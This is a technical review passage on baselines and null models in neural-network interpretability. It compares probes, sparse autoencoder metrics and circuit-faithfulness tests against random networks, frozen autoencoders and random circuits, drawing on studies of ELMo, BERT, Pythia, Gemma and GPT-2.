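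Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels and encoding the first 100 takes 100 bits. If the pattern is simple, the probe might give every later label a probability of 0.9, for a total of 237 bits. If the probe has to memorize many words, it might give the next 400 labels a probability of 0.6 and the last 500 a probability of 0.9. The total is then 471 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode, compared with 173 for the real ones. The difference was much larger on the first layer above the word vectors, where the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96.

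They say that accuracy gives the wrong answer for the word vectors. That claim seems correct to me only if it is about ease of learning, because these vectors ignore context.

The random tags depend only on the word, so they are easier to predict from word vectors than the real tags, which sometimes depend on the sentence. Their longer code shows that they also take more examples to learn. Voita and Titov say this code is at least twice as long as the code for the real tags in every layer, but for the word vectors it is 1.75 times as long.

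One advantage of code length is that it is more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on the word vectors was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes higher for the random ones, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The last two columns of the table show, for accuracy and for online code length, how much of the first layer's improvement over the word vectors also appeared with random weights.

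| Task | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer | Share by accuracy | Share by code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 68% | 62% |
| Grammatical relations | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Types of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 16% | 12% |
| Who did what to whom | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 31% | 9% |

With the random layer as the baseline, accuracy and code length nearly agree on the first three tasks. Both indicate that training the layer mattered far more for phrase types than for parts of speech.

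### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that the activations R reveal about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average cross-entropy loss per label can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information the activations carry about the label, and the best available probe gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorization should count against a probe, since learning a language involves memorizing words.

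They do agree that probes need a baseline, and they use a second probe that receives only a context-free vector for the word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits with fastText word vectors and to 0.23 bits with activations from the language model BERT. BERT's gain over the baseline is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. It beat a simpler baseline, with word vectors that started out random, in all eleven, by 7% to 31%. FastText vectors are trained on large amounts of text, so the fastText baseline already includes some learning. In Turkish, BERT scored 4.2% below fastText. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they can't actually contain less information than the fastText vectors, which means even these strong probes missed some of it.

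Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a network gives every sentence different activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. The same is true of an untrained network if its activations also differ for every sentence. A perfect probe would then score the same on both networks, so we could learn nothing about training from its score.

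They conclude that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, but they don't propose a measure. Code length is one candidate. Their argument supports using strong probes to find out whether information is present at all. But a strong probe can hide the difference between trained and untrained networks, as it did when Zhang and Bowman trained theirs on all the data.

### A hundred random BERTs

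*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports two analyses of a BERT with random weights. Both used 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over all the words in each sentence. One analysis looked for correlations between the sentiment of the sentences and the principal components of each layer, the directions in which its activations vary most. Some components correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. As in the salmon study, the paper deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and it says these correlations would probably not survive a correction.

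The other analysis trained a simple probe, which predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction would probably not remove this result, because random layers still preserve information about which words a sentence contains.

The paper's appendix therefore compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 random networks. It calculates the p-value with the permutation formula, using the random networks in place of shuffles.

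For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always choosing the most common tag.

BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though its lead over the random networks wasn't significant. The lead grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a different way of combining the words might have made it significant. The outer layers also contain information about parts of speech, but according to the paper, much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

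In the experiment described earlier on the locations of places, the random networks kept the trained word vectors. A probe on these vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, while a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. A trained network could therefore outperform the random one in its last layer just by preserving the information in the word vectors, so the word vectors are the stricter baseline here. The lead of about 25 standard deviations over random layers also can't be compared directly with the lead of 100 over guessing, because the two figures come from different layers.

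Even when a test randomizes all the weights, a random network can still pass it one time in twenty at the 0.05 level, and more often if researchers test many layers without correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper's claim that no dead salmon artefacts can remain after such a test is therefore too strong.

### Concepts made from random pictures

Probes can also help test whether a network uses a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear probe to tell apart the network's activations on the two sets. The concept vector is the direction in which the probe's score for "striped" rises fastest. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for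 which a small step in this direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

A probe trained on two sets of random pictures also produces a vector that gets a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, with the same striped pictures and different random ones. They accept the concept if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on pairs of random sets, and requires p < 0.01. The random vectors' scores often average very close to 0.5, but a single vector may score far from it. If the same changes in activation raise the output for most zebra photographs, a random direction will tend to raise it for nearly all of them or nearly none.

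*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test in TCAV. It explains that the scores of meaningless vectors aren't normally distributed and that the test underestimates how much they vary.

The large number of runs can make this worse. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of random pictures whose score for zebras happens to average 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across runs. With 500 runs, the standard error is 0.009 and p is about 0.001. The test correctly shows that this set scores above 0.5, but another random set might score just as far below 0.5.

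*Robust Semantic Interpretability* replaces the t-test with a permutation test. The test shuffles which pictures count as examples of the concept 500 times, trains a new vector after each shuffle, and compares the real vector's score with the scores of these new vectors. The paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, so with the permutation formula, 500 shuffles are enough for at most 25 tests at the 0.05 level. It advises increasing the number of shuffles in proportion to the number of layers.

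## Do sparse autoencoder scores separate learned features from random ones?

Unlike a probe, which can only find the property its labels describe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and can find properties nobody thought to look for. Without labels, though, there are no correct answers to score it against.

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a few active latents with different strengths. Its decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies the directions of the active latents by their strengths and adds them up to approximate the original activation. Training makes the approximation more accurate while keeping most latents inactive. In a typical experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on the language model Gemma-2-2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 73,728 latents, about 160 of which are active at a time.

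### Four scores and their chance values

Explained variance measures how good the copy is:

1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

As with R², always outputting the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

For the auto-interpretability score, one language model describes a latent from passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used set of SAE tests, uses 14 new passages per latent. Ten are random and four activate the latent, so a model that always answers "no" scores 71%. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages of each kind, which lowers that figure to 50%, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable.

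Sparse probing checks whether single latents match known concepts, such as "this text is in French". The researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, trains a probe on that latent alone, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. Some versions use the best five latents. When the two classes are equally common, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.50.

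RAVEL is a causal test of whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. The researcher copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and puts the altered activation back into the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The final score is the average of one score for changing the target fact and another for preserving the rest. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, so its final score is about 0.5.

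One failed SAE in the tables of Korznikov and colleagues explained 0.000 of the variance but still scored 0.500 on sparse probing and 0.485 on causal editing. The realistic maximum for causal editing is also below 1. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method trained specifically for these edits.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept the SAE method and randomized the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, led some readers to compare it to the dead salmon fMRI study. The revised version appeared at ICLR 2026.

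They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three random versions and a control:

- All weights random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.
- The model's own starting weights, from before its training.
- A noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for every word it reads. The word "cat" is a different input each time it occurs.

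Heap and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each version, at several layers, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and was then used for fuzzing, a test in which some words in a passage are marked and the model judges from the description whether they are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5.

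For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping results, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs for some of the models on ten times as much text and got similar results.

The noise control suggests that the random models did so well because they still receive the same vector for every occurrence of a word, and a latent can respond to that vector. In the largest model before training, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a model whose weights were all random, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

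Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find which few entries of z are nonzero. In small simulations, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The study does not establish which of the two effects matters more in language models.

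### Counting the words behind a latent

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random models. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated what share pᵢ of its total activity fell on each token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits.

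In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. But entropy can't measure quality by itself, because it was consistently high in the noise control, whose latents responded to many different words for no describable reason.

Combining entropy with auto-interpretability is more informative. In the random models, descriptions scored lower for latents that responded to more tokens. Only the trained models had latents with accurate descriptions that responded to many different tokens. This supports the forum thread's objection that single-word latents inflate the scores for random networks. It is also evidence that SAEs on trained models find something learned in training. Heap and colleagues agree, and limit their criticism to averages of auto-interpretability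 scores.

### Earlier comparisons that the trained models won

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random models. In one of them, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that model size explains why their results differ, since their random models scored relatively low at small sizes and caught up at larger ones. The evidence for this is mixed, because their figure captions describe trained and random scores as similar even for the 70-million-parameter model.

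The scoring method may matter too. According to the overview by Oikarinen and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity, which accounts for the activity's strength, whereas fuzzing tests only whether the marks are in the right place.

In the other study, from 2024, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained board-game networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that in language, rarity goes together with specific meaning, as in the word "serendipitous", so an SAE that selects for rarely active directions will find meaningful ones even in the raw input. In chess, a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

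The board-game study also differed in that it checked latents against known facts about the board, while an auto-interpretability test accepts any latent that someone can describe. A latent for "Stark" passes an auto-interpretability test but would probably match nothing on a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

### Accurate copies from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data with known features so that they could check what SAEs learned. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with the correct number of latents and the correct number active.

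The test of whether an SAE had found a feature was the cosine similarity between the feature and the closest direction in the decoder, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.35.

When all features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for instance, had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of them. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

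The second result is less damaging than it seems. With the feature frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses the rest mostly misses features that hardly ever occur. Those may still be the features a researcher cares about, such as one that represents a rare dangerous behaviour.

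The first result is harder to excuse. It shows that zero is too low a baseline for explained variance. If the data are spread evenly in all directions, a fixed set of 20 directions in 100 dimensions can explain about 20% of the variance. An SAE does better because it can use a different 20 of its 3,200 directions for each activation. With so many to choose from, some combination will fit fairly well even if every direction is wrong.

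But results on artificial data depend on the set-up. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on a different artificial dataset with 16,384 features. When he paired the SAEs' directions with the true features, the average similarity within pairs was mostly between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage on their artificial data disappeared in the real language models they tested.

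### Freezing one half of the autoencoder

For real language models, which have no such answer key, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that kept some of their random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what activates each latent, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
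- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can learn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained all versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. The rescaled columns use 0.5 as the baseline and 1 as the maximum.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Rescaled | Causal editing | Rescaled |
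|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.44 | 0.720 | 0.44 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.32 | 0.728 | 0.46 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.38 | 0.554 | 0.11 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.28 | 0.641 | 0.28 |

The paper's abstract states that "our baselines match fully-trained SAEs" and compares baseline scores with those of trained SAEs on three metrics: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing.

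The text of the paper gives an auto-interpretability score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The strictly frozen versions also explained far less variance. In the JumpReLU design, they reached 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE and 0.79 for the soft-frozen one.

The summary rows in the paper's tables have the same problem. For each score, they compare the fully trained SAE's single result with the best result from five frozen variants, so the baselines have more chances to come close.

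In the appendix's significance tests, fully trained SAEs scored significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper says that about a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons were not significant, but the share is 19 of 60, or nearly a third. Ten of those 19 involve the soft-frozen decoder, which accounts for only 12 of the 60 comparisons. The strictly frozen versions did significantly worse in 39 of the other 48. With three runs per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

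Some of the remaining ties are weak evidence about SAEs. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, which is about the score for an edit that does nothing. By these layers, the model may already have passed the information about Paris on to later words, so changing the activation at "Paris" would come too late. Karvonen and colleagues describe this effect for a spelling task. If it also applies here, only the layer 12 results can show whether the latents are useful for editing.

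### Is the soft-frozen decoder a null model?

A null model would have to lack learned directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the random start, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction at this limit can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose u freely. If u is a true feature of the model, w has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far beyond anything that chance would produce.

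Korznikov and colleagues defend the soft-frozen SAE by calculating that the probability of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This makes it practically impossible for the SAE to contain the true directions by luck, so they conclude that its good scores must come from combining nearly random directions. But the calculation rules out only close matches. The scores could still come from thousands of directions that are each partly aligned with a feature, combined with an encoder that has learned to detect when the feature is present.

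They also tightened the limit, which lets readers check directly how much the learned part contributes. The last row of the table adds the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest possible learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
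| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores barely drop between 0.80 and 0.95. However, going from 0.95 to fully frozen lowers the editing score by 0.12, three quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. A small learned part therefore accounts for most of the editing gain over the frozen decoder, so a version that includes it is not a null model for editing.

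Korznikov and colleagues noticed that ordinary SAEs change their directions little in early training, when they make most of their progress. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starts. The soft-frozen SAE's good results suggest that the JumpReLU SAE could have stopped moving its directions at that point without losing much. A large part of a decoder direction that someone reads as the model's own feature may therefore be left over from the random start.

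### Which half of the autoencoder a score tests

In the table above, sparse probing does not improve when the decoder can learn, because probing uses only the activity of the latents, which comes from the encoder. The same is true of auto-interpretability.

Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's decoder direction. He also built an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights, and set a single threshold so that it had about as many active latents as the trained SAE. The table gives averages over three runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

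| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined the SAE's reconstructions but left two of the three scores unchanged. In the frozen-decoder SAE, a trained encoder still controls the latents, so its 0.692 on probing is not a score for random latents. The proper null model for probing and auto-interpretability is the SAE with a frozen encoder, which did worse on both.

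Chanin's random SAE did clearly worse than trained SAEs on all three scores. This seems to contradict a finding he cites from Korznikov and colleagues, that random baselines match trained SAEs. But each of their baselines had a trainable encoder, decoder or both, whereas only the threshold was trainable in Chanin's.

The random SAE scores 0.694 on auto-interpretability, slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". Rescaled with 0.71 as the baseline, the trained SAE's score of 0.790 becomes about 0.27. For probing, 0.50 is far too low a baseline, because the random SAE scores 0.744. Raising the baseline from 0.50 to 0.744 lowers the trained SAE's rescaled score from 0.72 to 0.45.

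SAEBench's version of the RAVEL editing test replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction before the model continues. If the reconstruction is poor, the model loses facts about Paris that the edit was supposed to preserve. This probably explains why the random SAE scored 0.291, well below the 0.5 for making no edit. The low score shows that its reconstructions are poor, but not whether its latents represent different facts separately. The frozen decoder is a fairer comparison for that question because its reconstructions preserve much more of the activation.

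### The best of 73,728 latents

Random latents do well on sparse probing because the researcher picks the best of a very large number of them. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that in a large enough dictionary, some latents will correlate with any given concept.

Random latents can score above chance because each one responds to some random mixture of the information in the activation, so a few of them respond more to French than to other languages. Choosing the best latent does not explain these scores, because the probe's accuracy is measured on texts that played no part in the choice. If all latents were pure noise, the one that looked best in training would still score about 0.50 on the new texts.

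Suppose the accuracies of random latents on new texts are normally distributed with mean 0.52 and standard deviation 0.03. If the researcher could always identify the best latent, it would score about 0.62 in a dictionary of 2,304 latents and about 0.65 in one of 73,728, even though a typical latent is no better in the larger dictionary. Real latents overlap, which reduces the effective number of tries.

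When a score is the best of many candidates, the null must include the same search. Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with probes that read activation values without an SAE. These probes scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, apparently using one value each, and the frozen encoder's 0.638 is no better than this trivial baseline. But the baseline has only 2,304 values to choose from, while the SAEs in the main comparison had about 65,000 latents, so part of an SAE's lead could come from having more candidates. Comparing it with a random SAE that has the same number of latents, and about the same number active, removes that advantage.

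### Rare latents and broad descriptions

Base rates also distort the scores of written descriptions, because most latents are active on very little text. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The table compares a perfect description with one that matches only half of those 1,000 passages, one that matches all of them and 1,000 others, and one that matches no passages.

| Score | Perfect | Too narrow | Too broad | Fits nothing |
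|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the description. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on all others. Ordinary accuracy is nearly useless here, since a description that fits no passages scores 0.99. Recall and balanced accuracy fall when a description is too narrow, but hardly change when it is twice as broad as it should be.

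Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for metrics. The missing labels test takes the correct description of a neuron and randomly deletes half of the inputs it covers. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the description covers twice as many. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for at least 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on vision and language models and on ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly.

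Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, intersection over union, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. For ideal neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

This test adds random inputs, whereas a real description that is too broad usually adds related ones, as "animal" does for a neuron that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with broader categories of this kind and got nearly the same results. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passed even though it depends heavily on a neuron's average activity.

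Even a good metric can fail with the wrong test passages. To save money, many studies of language models take half of their passages from those that activate the neuron most and half at random. With this sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when all passages were sampled uniformly. In the example above, the broad description wrongly covers about 1% of all passages. A random sample of 25 passages will miss all of these about 78% of the time, leaving the mistake undetected.

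Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Correlation was better than any other metric at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, but it did worse than most of them with the sampling method that needs fewer resources.

The same arithmetic applies to auto-interpretability scores for SAEs, because their test sets contain a much higher proportion of activating passages than ordinary text does. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in a thousand, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time on both activating and other passages. With 50 passages of each kind, the score is 0.95. But in ordinary text, the judge would label about 51 passages in a thousand as active, and the latent would be active on only one of them, so someone using the description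 to find activating passages would be wrong about 98% of the time.

### Passing the null is not enough

Chanin's 2026 audit also covers two SAEBench scores that look excellent when judged by null models alone, since both dropped to about zero with random weights and with a shuffled decoder. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that recognizes professions partly by gender, and measures how much switching off the latents most related to gender reduces this bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one profession damages the probe for that profession more than the probes for others.

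SCR and TPP scores also fell as the SAEs trained when researchers switched off 500 latents, as though training made an SAE worse. Chanin built an ideal SAE from the true features of artificial data. At the standard setting of 10 latents, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores had no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

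Sparse probing did better on the artificial data. SAEs with better-matched directions generally got higher probing scores, but mostly not on concepts that the SAE was too small to cover. However, with 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on concepts that corresponded to a single feature, so the score can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one in that setting.

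Chanin also ran each score several times on the same SAE to measure how much it varied by chance. For sparse probing with one latent, he estimates that two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for a single run of each to be informative. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment was smaller, at 0.029. For auto-interpretability with 200 latents, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Scores of 0.88 and 0.90 from one run each are therefore compatible with no real difference, or with a difference twice as large as the one observed.

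The most reliable score in the audit was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. With one latent per probe, it can detect differences of about 0.004. It still needs a null model, since Chanin's random SAE scored 0.745 with five latents per probe, and the trained one scored 0.881. It also ranked closely related SAEs inconsistently. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and with 16 latents per probe, a different variant scored highest in each round.

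## Can random circuits and random networks pass causal tests?

SCR, TPP and RAVEL are called causal tests because they intervene on the network while it runs. SCR and TPP switch latents off, and RAVEL edits them. Many researchers trust causal tests more than probes, since a probe can find information that the network never uses. Causal tests still need null models, because a random part of a network can sometimes reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and a random network can appear to carry out an algorithm.

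### Removing everything outside the circuit

Researchers define a circuit by treating the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge runs from one node to another that uses its output. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output.

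To score a circuit, researchers run the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, or disabled. The nodes in the circuit still need input from the rest of the network, so researchers have to supply substitute values. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes two common choices: zeros, or activations from a run on a similar input.

For example, the language model GPT-2 small tends to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The researcher changes 1973 to 1901, runs the model on the new sentence and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, but uses the saved activations on every edge outside the circuit. These activations contain no information about the number 73. If the model still tends to continue with a number above 73, the circuit is enough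 to supply that information.

The faithfulness score is the average gap between the full model M and the circuit C:

F = average of |s(M(x)) − s(C(x))|ᵏ

Here s measures performance on the task, such as the probability of the correct years minus that of the wrong ones, and k is 1 or 2. Lower scores are better. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The discoverers of the IOI circuit reported a faithfulness score of 0.2, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether this is good without a reference point.

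### Random circuits

Shi and colleagues tested this circuit and five others. The IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which compares years, are from GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, completes repeated sequences. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two come from networks that the program Tracr compiled from written algorithms, so their correct circuits are known.

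Each random circuit combined random walks through the graph from input to output, with paths added until the circuit had the required number of edges. This is a better null than picking single edges at random, because many of those edges would not be on a complete path from input to output. Each comparison used 100 random circuits.

The sufficiency test checks whether the real circuit is unusually faithful. Its null hypothesis is that the real circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. Rejecting this at the 0.05 level with 100 random circuits requires the real circuit to beat at least 96 of them. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of their model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat even those containing 90%.

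A random circuit of that size can be easy to beat because it often leaves out edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit leaves out each edge with a probability of 10%, it contains all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues expect a random circuit to match a correct circuit only if it contains that circuit. In their results, the rate at which random circuits did as well roughly followed the probability that they contained the real one.

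The partial necessity test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Its null hypothesis is that removing the real circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time. All four circuits that researchers had discovered passed when the random circuits were the same size and came from outside the real circuit. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could share edges with the real one.

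Shi and colleagues got a strange result when they removed larger random circuits. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a similar sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. This may be because replacing everything amounts to running the model on the similar sentence, while replacing only a part mixes two sentences in a way the model has never seen. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

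All these random circuits come from trained networks. They show whether the researchers picked the right edges, but not whether an untrained network would also contain a circuit that passes.

### Three stricter tests

The other three tests compare the circuit with an ideal one.

- Equivalence: the null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the full model on about half of the examples, here between 40% and 60%.
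- Independence: the null hypothesis is that once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores on the same examples.
- Minimality: the null hypothesis, tested for each edge, is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of useless edges. To get useless edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change, at least 1,000 times per circuit.

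| Circuit | Examples where it beats the full model | p-value for independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (two circuits) | Always tied | 1.000 | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

None of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The test counts how often a circuit performs worse than its network but not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails as badly as a useless one. The paper lists the compiled circuits as passing, but the test can't be run on them because they perform identically to their networks.

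Of those four circuits, only the induction circuit passed the independence test. The p-value of 0.000 for greater-than comes from the formula b/B, which Phipson and Smyth warn against, but the correct formula would probably lead to the same verdict. Failing this test doesn't prove a circuit is wrong. If some sentences are harder than others for any part of the network, the scores will be related even when the remaining network can't do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that other pathways can compensate when researchers disable a component, so the remaining network may do work it doesn't normally do.

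A circuit passes each of these three tests when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. The induction data consist of only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass.

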